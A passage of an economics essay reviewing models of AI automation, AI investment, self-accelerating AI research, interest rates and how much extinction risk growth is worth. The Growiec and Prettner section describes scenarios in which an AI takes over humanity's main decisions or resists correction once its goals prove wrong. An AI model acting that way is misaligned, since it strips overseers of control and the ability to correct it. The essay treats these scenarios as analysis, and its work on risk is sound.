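would maximise the firms' combined profits. (Both formulas apply when the answers lie between 0 and 1.) If $k$ equals the wage, a monopolist automates 35% of its tasks, two rivals automate 52.5% each, and ten automate 66.5%. With very many firms the figure approaches 70%, twice the joint optimum. Seeing the problem coming doesn't help, because automating this much is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on each automated task, equal to the lost sales the firm ignores, would correct the incentive, whereas a universal basic income would leave it unchanged.

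The mechanism depends on where the money saved by automating goes. In the basic model, owners spend none of their income in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption in an extension and report that some excess automation remains. I'm less sure about the size of the loss to society, because the paper's welfare measures count wages and profits in money. Each firm in the basic model produces the same amount whether it automates or not, so weaker spending lowers prices without lowering output. People who kept their jobs can then buy the same goods for less, and the welfare measures leave out this benefit. Firms in the model also choose only once how much to automate. A firm that wants to automate 70% rather than 35% has more to gain from AI, but the model doesn't specify when it automates.

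### When private adoption is too slow

The same kind of spillover can instead discourage investment. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas contrast their model with older "big push" models of industrialisation, in which no firm invests because its customers are too poor, although all firms would profit if they invested together. AI adoption would resemble this if it mainly raised incomes, or if a firm's AI system were useful only once its suppliers and customers had one too.

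Market power can also delay adoption. In *Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira, 2006), monopoly power lowers wages, which gives firms less reason to buy machines. Under the cost rule, a firm that can push the clerk's wage from $30 to $15 will wait the extra year.

Finally, other firms learn from early adopters. The first hospital to reorganise its appointments around AI might spend $1 million finding out what works, and its neighbours could then copy the result for $200,000 each. Every hospital therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first. Lehr and Restrepo leave this learning out of their calculation and say that their tax should be added to whatever subsidy is needed to correct for it. If the right subsidy for learning were 10% of the cost of adoption and the right tax for displacement were 7.5%, the government should still pay firms a net subsidy of 2.5% to adopt sooner.

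## How expected gains draw investment into AI

AI companies order chips and build data centres years before they know how many customers they will have. Expected gains can therefore speed up research before AI has added much to output.

Economists usually describe a loop in which output pays for computing power and research, these improve AI, and better AI raises output. The loop can speed up even if nobody decides to invest a larger share of output. If an economy always puts 1% of its output into AI and AI then doubles output, spending on AI doubles too. Expected gains increase investment further only if they lead someone to raise that share, giving up other spending now for more output later. Many models of the loop leave out that decision.

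### The three modules of GATE

GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, includes the decision. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three modules.

The first turns money into computing power, or compute. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer calculations, and the compute needed for a given result has halved every 9 to 16 months. Epoch AI therefore tracks effective compute $C$, which is the stock of chips adjusted for the quality of the software:

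$$\dot C = \frac{\dot S}{S}\,C - \delta C + I H S.$$

Here $S$ is the efficiency of software, $H$ is the number of calculations a dollar of new hardware can do in a year, and $I$ is spending on chips. About 30% of the stock of chips ($\delta$) wears out or goes out of date each year. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only chips not yet bought, which gives buyers some reason to wait for the next generation. Spending on research raises both $S$ and $H$, with diminishing returns and an eventual physical ceiling.

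In the second module, compute determines which tasks AI can do. Substantial automation begins once the largest training run passes a threshold, and each further tenfold increase automates an equal share of tasks. If the threshold is $10^{28}$ calculations and full automation takes $10^{36}$, each tenfold increase automates an eighth of the tasks that people still did at the start. Running a model for longer can partly replace training it for longer. At one exchange rate that Epoch AI considers, a hundred times more running time on a task has the same effect as ten times more training. Any compute that isn't used for training powers "digital workers" that do the automated tasks.

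The third module combines digital workers with people, machines and land to produce output. By default the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the remaining human tasks hold back the total. A social planner then divides output between consumption, chips, research on hardware, research on software, and ordinary capital. The planner maximises

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-(\beta - n)t}\,\frac{c(t)^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}\,dt,$$

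where $c$ is consumption per person, $\beta$ is impatience, $n$ is population growth and $\eta$ is the curvature of utility. Each dollar that goes into chips lowers $c$ today and raises it later.

### The price of hurrying

Without some friction, the planner would buy a vast number of chips on the first day. GATE prevents this with adjustment costs, which make chips more expensive the faster the stock grows. A chip factory takes roughly two years to build, and its suppliers can't expand overnight either. If purchases in a year equal a fraction $x$ of the existing stock, the average price of a chip rises above its normal level by the factor

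$$\frac{(1+ax)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a x}.$$

Epoch AI considers values of $\chi$ above 2. With $\chi = 3$ and $a = 1$ year, buying chips equal to 10% of the existing stock costs 10% more per chip than usual. Each chip costs 2.3 times the usual price when buying enough to double the stock, and 4.3 times when buying enough to triple it. Ignoring depreciation, a planner who triples the stock in equal steps over two years pays less than half as much as one who triples it in one year.

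In this formula, the planner spends more on speeding up research until the extra cost outweighs the benefit of earlier automation, so a larger expected gain leads to faster research. GATE takes the distance between the start and end of automation from an earlier model, Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023). In Davidson's model, the user instead sets how fast AI's share of spending grows, with a faster rate once AI has proved useful enough for investors to notice. This is a sensible guess about how investors behave, but the model doesn't represent them weighing returns against costs.

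Epoch AI uses a planner to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". As a result, GATE contains no rival developers, so nobody rushes a release to beat a competitor or holds one back to protect an existing product. It also has no wages, prices or interest rates, which real investors would look at first. The planner weighs faster automation only against the consumption people give up. Epoch AI suggests that the result may still be a reasonable forecast if the important markets are competitive.

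### Twenty-five trillion dollars

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner in the GATE model would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), gives a similar figure of nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI considers unrealistic. The planner spends this money well before AI produces much, in order to make it arrive sooner.

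Actual spending is much lower. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most AI infrastructure.

| Investment | Amount | Approximate share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, default settings, 2025 | $25 trillion | 24% |
| GATE with spillovers and uncertainty, 2025 | $16 trillion | 15% |
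| Five US firms, 2024 | $226 billion | 0.2% |
| Five US firms, 2025 | $381 billion | 0.4% |
| Five US firms, 2026 (forecast in June) | $755 billion | 0.7% |
| Five US firms, 2027 (estimate) | $1.09 trillion | 1% |

Since that forecast, Amazon has raised its 2026 plan by about $20 billion, Fortune reported in July in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. Alphabet raised its plan by a similar amount the same month. Together, the increases bring the total close to $800 billion. The comparison with GATE is rough, since the five firms' figures include warehouses and offices but leave out Chinese companies, smaller data-centre owners and most spending on researchers. Adjusting for these differences would not close the gap, which was more than sixtyfold in 2025.

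Potlogea and Ho explain the planner's enthusiasm for investing in AI by citing the world's wage bill of about $50 trillion a year, much of which AI would capture under full automation. The wage bill is a better measure of a private investor's incentive than of a planner's. When AI takes over a job, an investor can collect up to the whole wage, but society gains at most the value of the worker's freed time, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument about automation.

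### Spillovers and uncertainty

GATE has two optional add-ons that reduce investment. One represents knowledge spillovers. When a developer finds a better way to train models, rivals copy it, staff take it to their next employer, and customers benefit from lower prices. The user can represent a developer that ignores these benefits to others by setting the R&D wedge, the factor by which the planner underestimates what research spending achieves. At a wedge of 10, the planner treats a research budget of $100 million as if it could do only $10 million worth of research, and never corrects the error.

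Potlogea and Ho find that a wedge of 10 barely changes investment in 2025, because the wedge applies only to research. Chips and factories keep their full return, and the planner invests heavily in them. Real developers, however, don't receive the full return on their chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that the benefit people get from chatbots is substantially larger than the revenue of the firms that provide them. A wedge on research alone therefore understates how much weaker a company's incentive is than the planner's. It also leaves out business stealing, which strengthens the company's incentive.

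The other add-on makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. In Potlogea and Ho's run, the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will stall at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will eventually do them all. Suppose a project costs $60 billion and pays $100 billion if automation continues but $10 billion if it stalls. The project is worthwhile if continued automation is certain, but at even odds it pays $55 billion on average, for an average loss of $5 billion. The planner also dislikes risk, which lowers investment further.

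The two possible futures look identical until AI reaches 30% of tasks, and the planner can find out which is true only by paying for larger training runs, not by waiting. This uncertainty reduces investment. With both add-ons active, investment in 2025 falls from 24% of world output to about 15%, still about forty times what the five firms spent.

Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why the gap is so large. The possible explanations they mention include expected regulation and taxes, the unknown cost of robots, investors' psychology, and errors in the model that investors can see. They conclude that the gap is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but that this evidence should be weighed against the harm AI could do.

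This result is probably better evidence about the model than about the real economy. With the same default settings, the world economy in GATE grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. GATE also assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task, and that software can replace manual workers without any robots. An investor who doubts either assumption would spend far less than the planner, even with no spillovers. The general conclusion that it pays to invest heavily long before the revenue arrives, if full automation is within reach, is more believable than the size of the investment.

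### What companies' own spending implies

Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction. They start with what firms actually spend and calculate how large a gain would justify it. Firms in their model add capital until the expected return on the last dollar just covers its cost. Leaving out adjustment costs, this means

$$\alpha\left(\frac{z}{K}\right)^{1-\alpha}\left[(1-p) + p\,b^{1-\alpha}\right] = i + \delta.$$

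On the left, $z$ is the productivity of the AI sector, $K$ is its capital, $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, and $p$ is the chance that a boom will multiply productivity by $b$ next year. On the right, $i$ is the return investors require and $\delta$ is depreciation.

When a boom doubles the AI sector's productivity, firms want twice as much capital, and spending surges as they rush to install it. Wachter and Wachter find that the surge they project through 2027 makes sense if the sector's productivity has risen by a factor of about 2.7. Firms also invest more ahead of another boom if they expect one. With a capital share of one third, a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold rise in productivity increases the amount of capital firms want today by 78%.

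The link between expected gains and investment is explicit here, and firms with shareholders make the decisions. Wachter and Wachter argue that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. AI infrastructure was 1.2% of US output in 2025, and they expect it to reach 2.4% in 2026, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s. The implied addition to US output by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, depending on how many more booms occur. Even the lowest figure is far above Acemoglu's estimate.

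Investment growth also seems to be concentrated in firms that are optimistic about AI. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* attributes all growth in capital investment by US public companies since 2024 to firms that are positive about AI. Investment by the rest shrank slightly. But a company may be positive about AI because it sells chips or cloud computing and already has the orders, which would also explain why it is investing.

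The factor of 2.7 depends on why firms are spending. Wachter and Wachter assume that firms are responding to higher productivity, but a company could also build data centres because it fears losing customers to a rival. Some of what they measure as an expected gain to the economy could then be competition for the same customers. Investors can also be wrong even when they spend a lot of their own money, as they were in the telecommunications boom.

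### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers also have an unusual reason to invest in AI, since they can use it to make better AI. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. If each improvement makes the next one easier, progress might accelerate without further investment.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would happen. They call it self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI algorithms, $\dot A$ the rate at which researchers improve them, and $C$ now the capabilities of the resulting AI. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{X,Z}$ is the percentage change in $X$ that follows a 1% change in $Z$. The condition is

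$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term is the $\phi$ of the earlier research equation, which is well below one in most industries. The second term is the new loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Suppose the first term is 0.4. If the loop adds 0.5, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of discovery by only 0.9%, so percentage growth slows. If the loop adds 0.7, the pace rises by 1.1% and growth speeds up. Growth can therefore accelerate without complete automation of research, and complete automation does not guarantee acceleration.

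To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three numbers:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research effort per unit of capability} \times \text{capability per unit of efficiency} > 1.$$

The first is the $r$ defined earlier, which they put at 1 because algorithms have improved about threefold a year and research inputs have grown at about the same rate. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI, and put the third number at 6.5. The condition then holds if one extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

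The current productivity gain per point appears to be below the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

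One analysis concludes that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining but that the feedback loop behind it is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The conclusion is more sensitive to the inputs than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that estimate in their formula raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% gain. But if AI has made engineers twice as productive, the gain is about 4% per point, which is below either threshold. The conclusion therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve and how much AI raises engineers' productivity, which AI companies could measure but mostly don't publish.

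Other constraints could stop an acceleration after it starts. Researchers need compute for experiments, and some recent algorithms work well only in very large training runs. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that some research has to happen in sequence. A million AI researchers working in parallel may not finish that research much sooner than a thousand would. AI might also become excellent at improving its own code while remaining mediocre at most paid work. Algorithmic progress could then accelerate without raising revenue, and investors would have no new reason to pay for the next round of chips.

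### Research loops that include the economy

The model includes investment again once compute can grow. Suppose a developer always spends the same share of its revenue on compute, and doubling its compute raises revenue by 60%. Each round of reinvestment then increases compute by a smaller percentage than the last, unless algorithms improve. If doubling compute instead raises revenue by 120%, growth speeds up even without better algorithms.

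*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with research loops in several industries. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to AI trends, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it as long as automation advances fast enough.

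Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives judgement-based estimates of the chance that each feedback loop alone could sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for more chip production. The loop with the best odds, chip production, is also the one that needs new factories, so it would probably take the longest to get going and depend most on investors.

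Cunningham and colleagues' model represents research in more detail than GATE does, but it assumes the link from gains to investment and doesn't explain how much investors would pay. It assumes that compute and data accumulate in proportion to output, and it leaves the decision to automate AI research for future work. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that most of the money AI developers spend comes from outside investors rather than current customers. A developer's budget can therefore triple because investors have become more optimistic, or collapse while its revenue is still growing. The model can't represent either case because it ties compute to revenue at a fixed rate.

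Local politics can also interrupt the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Saving and interest rates

A larger expected gain also makes investment more expensive. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates rise. In the standard model without uncertainty, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has the same form as the Treasury's discount rate, without the catastrophe term:

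$$i = \beta + \eta\,g,$$

where $\beta$ is impatience, $\eta$ is the curvature of utility and $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person. With impatience of 1% and a curvature of 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. If people come to expect growth of 10%, the rate rises to 11%. A payment of $100 in ten years' time is then worth $35 today instead of $74.

How much higher interest rates slow AI depends on how long the equipment lasts. A $1 billion cluster of chips that loses 30% of its value each year has to earn $330 million a year at an interest rate of 3%, and $410 million at 11%, about a quarter more. A $1 billion power station that loses 3% a year has to earn $60 million at the lower rate and $140 million at the higher one, more than twice as much. Higher rates would discourage investment in the power stations that AI needs more than investment in chips.

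The same effect occurs in GATE, where a higher $\eta$ makes the planner consume more now and invest less. But GATE does not produce an interest rate that could be compared with bond market rates.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make that comparison in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023). They argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates would already be high. Expecting a catastrophe would also raise them, just as it raises the Treasury's discount rate. They find that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Because rates were low in early 2023, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years. That conclusion predates most of the spending in the table above.

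The inference is weaker if investors think AI might transform the economy but are far from certain. In the formula, a 10% chance of 10% growth instead of 2% adds only 0.8 percentage points to the interest rate. Uncertainty also makes people want safe assets, which pushes the rate on government bonds back down. Wachter and Wachter calculate that if expected long-run growth were about 7% a year but very uncertain, the safe interest rate would rise by only half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares would rise by three points. A company selling shares to fund data centres would therefore pay considerably more to raise the money.

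Wachter and Wachter don't include this higher cost in their estimate from investment data, which assumes that global investors supply capital at a fixed return. If the annual cost of AI capital rose from 35% to 38.5% of its value, the productivity boom needed to justify current spending would rise from 2.7 to about 3.1.

By contrast, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) finds that long-term US interest rates typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. The formula implies that investors had lowered their growth forecasts or had come to think that extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. The study covers few releases, and a change in rates measures only surprise, so even a very capable model could disappoint investors who had expected a better one.

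Expecting AI can also give people a reason to save more. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), AI takes over human work on some future date, and each household's share of the income from AI labour depends on how much wealth it owns at that point. A household with twice as much wealth can receive twice as large a share. Households accept a lower return on ordinary capital because owning it also gives them a claim on this future income. Interest rates on loans rise well before AI arrives because borrowing to buy capital becomes more attractive.

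Much of this extra saving cancels out. If one household saves 10% more, its share of AI income rises, but if every household does the same, the shares don't change. Each household still has to save to keep its share from shrinking. Maresca derives saving from households' choices but takes the date of AI's arrival from forecasts, so saving more doesn't make AI arrive sooner in the model.

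## How much catastrophe risk growth is worth

The only thing GATE's planner gives up to get automation sooner is consumption. If AI could also kill everyone, a planner would have to weigh faster growth against the risk of extinction. Economists compare the two by looking at how much people pay to avoid small risks of death.

### When to stop

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published in 2024, sets out the simplest version of this choice. Society uses an advanced AI for $T$ years. In each year consumption grows at rate $g$, and there is a chance $d$ that the AI kills everyone. A planner chooses $T$ to maximise the chance of survival times the utility of the survivors:

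$$\max_T \; e^{-dT}\,u(c_0 e^{gT}).$$

Death has a utility of zero. One more year of AI therefore costs $d\,u(c)$ on average. It also raises consumption by a fraction $g$, which is worth $g\,c\,u'(c)$, where $u'(c)$ is the benefit of one extra unit of consumption. The planner keeps going while the gain exceeds the cost, and stops when

$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{d}.$$

Here $v$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about \$250,000. Consumption per person is about \$40,000, so $v$ starts at roughly 6. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

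Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and the hazard rate is 1%. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption ($v = 10$). At a curvature of 1 (log utility), $v$ equals $6 + \ln(c/c_0)$, so it reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with an $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%, chance of survival. At a curvature of 2, $v$ equals $7c/c_0 - 1$ and reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%. The planner stops after 4.5 years, with a 96% chance of survival.

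At a hazard rate of 2%, $g/d$ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never uses the AI at any of these curvatures. Jones says he made up both hazard rates. At 1.5%, the log planner would use the AI for about seven years instead of 40.

The 40-year gamble is also worth less than it seems. Averaged over survival and extinction, it is as good as a risk-free doubling of consumption. The 4.5-year gamble at a curvature of 2 is as good as a risk-free 9% rise in consumption. A modest error in the hazard rate could eliminate either gain.

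Although $T$ is a number of years, the model doesn't represent the passage of time, because all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If AI progressed twice as fast and were twice as dangerous per year, $g/d$ would still be 10, and the log planner would stop after 20 years instead of 40, with the same consumption and the same chance of survival. The rule therefore determines how far society should go with AI, but gives no reason to get there sooner.

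### Unlimited wealth and longer lives

In a second version of the model, society takes the whole extinction risk on the day it adopts AI, and Jones calculates the largest risk the planner would accept rather than never adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption becomes infinite immediately, and ordinary mortality may also halve.

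| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2, infinite wealth adds little utility. With $v$ at 6, people already have six sevenths of the utility that consumption can provide. Infinite wealth would add the last seventh, but ordinary growth would deliver half of that anyway, after discounting, so the planner accepts a risk of at most one fourteenth, or 7.1%. At a curvature of 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing.

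Halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This affects how much risk is worth accepting far more than greater wealth does, because extra consumption loses value as people get richer and extra years of life do not. At a curvature of 2 or more, the case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on medicine, so GDP growth figures are little help in judging it. The case would be weaker if less dangerous AI could find many of the same cures.

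### Why acceptable risks differ so much

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at much lower limits. They set out four uncertain steps: transformative AI arrives (with probability $p_1$), it takes over the main decisions from people ($p_2$), and its goals conflict with human flourishing ($p_3$). If its goals are good at first, it may still resist correction when they later turn out to be wrong ($p_4$). The chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control is

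$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2\,[\,p_3 + (1-p_3)\,p_4\,].$$

If each probability is 50%, this comes to 19%.

Growth also differs between the outcomes. Without transformative AI, it continues at 1.75% a year. If people keep control of the AI, growth is faster, but slow human decisions limit it. Growth reaches 20% to 30% a year only if an AI takes over and stays friendly, an outcome Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia. An AI that starts out friendly could still fail later, for instance by not recognising the side effects of growth, or by ceasing to work when people no longer know how to manage without it.

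The table gives the largest chance of immediate extinction that their planner would accept for growth of 30% a year.

| Curvature of utility | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no comparison possible | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

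(At a curvature of 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2%, welfare is infinite with or without AI.)

Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, which give a limit of 0.28%. At these settings, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away, and would never build an AI whose danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption. They also consider a planner with a curvature of 2 who faces a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction plus some chance that the AI later resists correction. This planner never builds AI, because 0.003% exceeds every figure in the bottom row.

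At that curvature, Jones's planner accepts a risk of 4.9% for growth of 10%, about 4,000 times the 0.0012% in this table. The main reason is that the two models differ in how good they assume life is today. The acceptable risk depends on how much people lose by dying, as well as on the curvature of utility. Jones estimates this loss from what people pay to reduce their risk of death. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption. Their results match a setting in which people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which is roughly the ratio if consumption is measured in dollars and a life on \$1 a year is treated as no better or worse than being dead.

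This has little effect at a curvature of 1, where a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption. At a curvature of 1.5, it is worth about 430 years of consumption, and at 2, about 47,000 years, or \$1.9 billion for an average American. With growth still at 30% and the discount rate at 3%, using Jones's value of 6 years instead raises the acceptable risk to 16% at a curvature of 1.5 and 8% at a curvature of 2. The planner still becomes more cautious as curvature rises, but no longer rejects almost every risk.

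A value above 6 could be right for extinction, though. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner give the evolutionary reason that people can partly insure against their own death by having children but can't insure against everyone's death. How much higher the value should be is an open question that can't be answered from what people pay for safer cars or jobs.

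### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones's *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025) considers spending money to make AI safer. According to Growiec and Prettner, it again treats AI development as a one-off risk. The values of life in *The A.I. Dilemma* already suggest that the right amount to spend is large. If avoiding one death is worth \$10 million, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth \$100,000 per person, or two and a half years of consumption.

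Growiec and Prettner calculate that with a curvature of 1, growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and cite an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications are about it.

Even very ineffective safety spending could be worthwhile, though a high willingness to pay doesn't show that money can buy safety. Suppose everyone gave up 1% of one year's consumption, or \$400 for an average American. At \$10 million per life, this would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.004 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.996%. The calculation counts only people alive today. The case for spending would fail if safety research had no effect, or if developers responded to safer AI by taking more risks elsewhere.

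### Risk from a technology and risk from reaching it

In Jones's first model, the danger ends when society stops using AI. Aschenbrenner and Trammell question whether stopping is safe. They distinguish state risk, which comes from being at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from moving to a new one. Stockpiled nuclear weapons are a state risk, because they could destroy civilisation even if nobody invented anything new, while an experiment that might go wrong is a transition risk. AI can involve both, since people can keep misusing released systems after research stops.

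With state risk alone, faster growth is safer in the long run. Suppose a society needs ten years to pass through a dangerous level of technology with a hazard rate of 1% a year. It faces a total risk of about 10%. If it gets through in five years, the risk is about 5%. For a whole path of technology, total risk is

$$X = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

where $\delta(A)$ is the hazard rate at technology level $A$ and $\dot A$ is the speed of progress. The chance of surviving for ever is $e^{-X}$. Faster progress raises $\dot A$ and lowers $X$, as long as $X$ is finite. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Permanent stagnation keeps the hazard rate where it is, so it also makes catastrophe certain eventually.

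This argument needs a reason to expect the future to be safer. Aschenbrenner and Trammell offer one in a model where a planner can spend part of potential consumption on safety. With $x$ as the share left for consumption, the hazard rate is

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0, \quad \beta > 1.$$

New technology raises the hazard rate unless people spend more on safety. Under the condition $\beta > \alpha$, the hazard rate falls if technology advances and people put all the extra output into safety. The condition $\beta > 1$ gives safety spending diminishing returns.

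A poor society spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rate rises as technology improves. As people get richer, extra consumption becomes less valuable to them and their future becomes more valuable, and eventually they spend enough on safety to bring the hazard rate down. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. Society has a positive chance of surviving in the long run only if the curvature of utility is above 1. Otherwise extra consumption stays too attractive, and even the best policy eventually leads to catastrophe.

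In their simulation, the hazard rate today is about 0.1% a year and keeps rising for about 25 years. The chance of long-run survival is 65%, and an immediate ten-year leap in technology raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. In the long run, the hazard rate falls by 0.4% a year. Potential consumption then grows by 2% a year, but actual consumption grows by only 0.8% because safety takes an ever larger share of output.

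The argument also requires that acceleration speed up safety technology as much as dangerous technology. Aschenbrenner and Trammell give an example in which safety improves with calendar time and only the dangerous technology accelerates. Enough acceleration then lowers the chance of survival to zero. AI could fit this case if companies accelerated capability research while safety research still needed years of testing.

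With transition risk, the effect of speed on total risk depends on how the hazard rate responds to speed. Let $w$ be the speed of development and suppose the hazard rate is proportional to $w^{\zeta}$. The time needed to make a given amount of progress is proportional to $1/w$, so the total risk is proportional to $w^{\zeta-1}$. If $\zeta$ is 1, speed makes no difference, as in Jones's stopping rule. For example, ten experiments that each carry a 1% risk are equally dangerous over five years or ten. If $\zeta$ is 2, perhaps because rushed teams check their work less carefully, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

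When both kinds of risk are present, an intermediate speed is safest. Suppose a stage of development takes ten years at normal speed, with a state risk of 0.1% a year. Development itself adds a risk of 1% a year, which rises with the square of speed. At normal speed the total risk is 11%. At a third of that speed the stage takes about 30 years and the total falls to about 6%, but going slower still would raise it. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's December 2025 version, as quoted in the business blog 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), states more generally that the growth rate that minimises risk can be finite, but stays positive as long as there is any state risk. The abstract of that version adds that this rate "may easily be high".

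How much risk is worth accepting to develop AI quickly depends on how the risk from AI compares with state risk, the ongoing risk of staying at the current level of technology. Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this perhaps ten- or a hundredfold. They think an AI that nobody can guarantee to be friendly would probably shorten it to decades. If they are right, state risk is a weak argument for developing AI quickly, though still a good argument against stopping all technology permanently.

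### Whose lives count

Ordinary deaths also continue during a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts them against waiting for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers only people who already exist, which is called a person-affecting view. About 170,000 of them die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing.

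Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it reduced everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. An immediate launch with a chance $x$ of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The comparison with surgery is Bostrom's own: a patient with severe heart disease may accept a dangerous operation because doing nothing is also fatal.

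One objection is that this leaves out everyone who might live later. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and leaves the view that counts them for future work, though he notes his earlier argument that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction. In defence of the narrower view, the people who would lose by waiting are alive now, and many moral theories give their claims priority over those of people who may never exist.

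Counting future people can make a planner more or less cautious, depending on whether AI also lowers mortality. Jones finds that as the discount rate approaches zero, the acceptable risk also falls to zero, even in exchange for infinite consumption, because an endless future is at stake. But if AI also halves mortality, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%. The birth rate in this calculation is constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. With a fixed number of births instead, and no discounting, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%.

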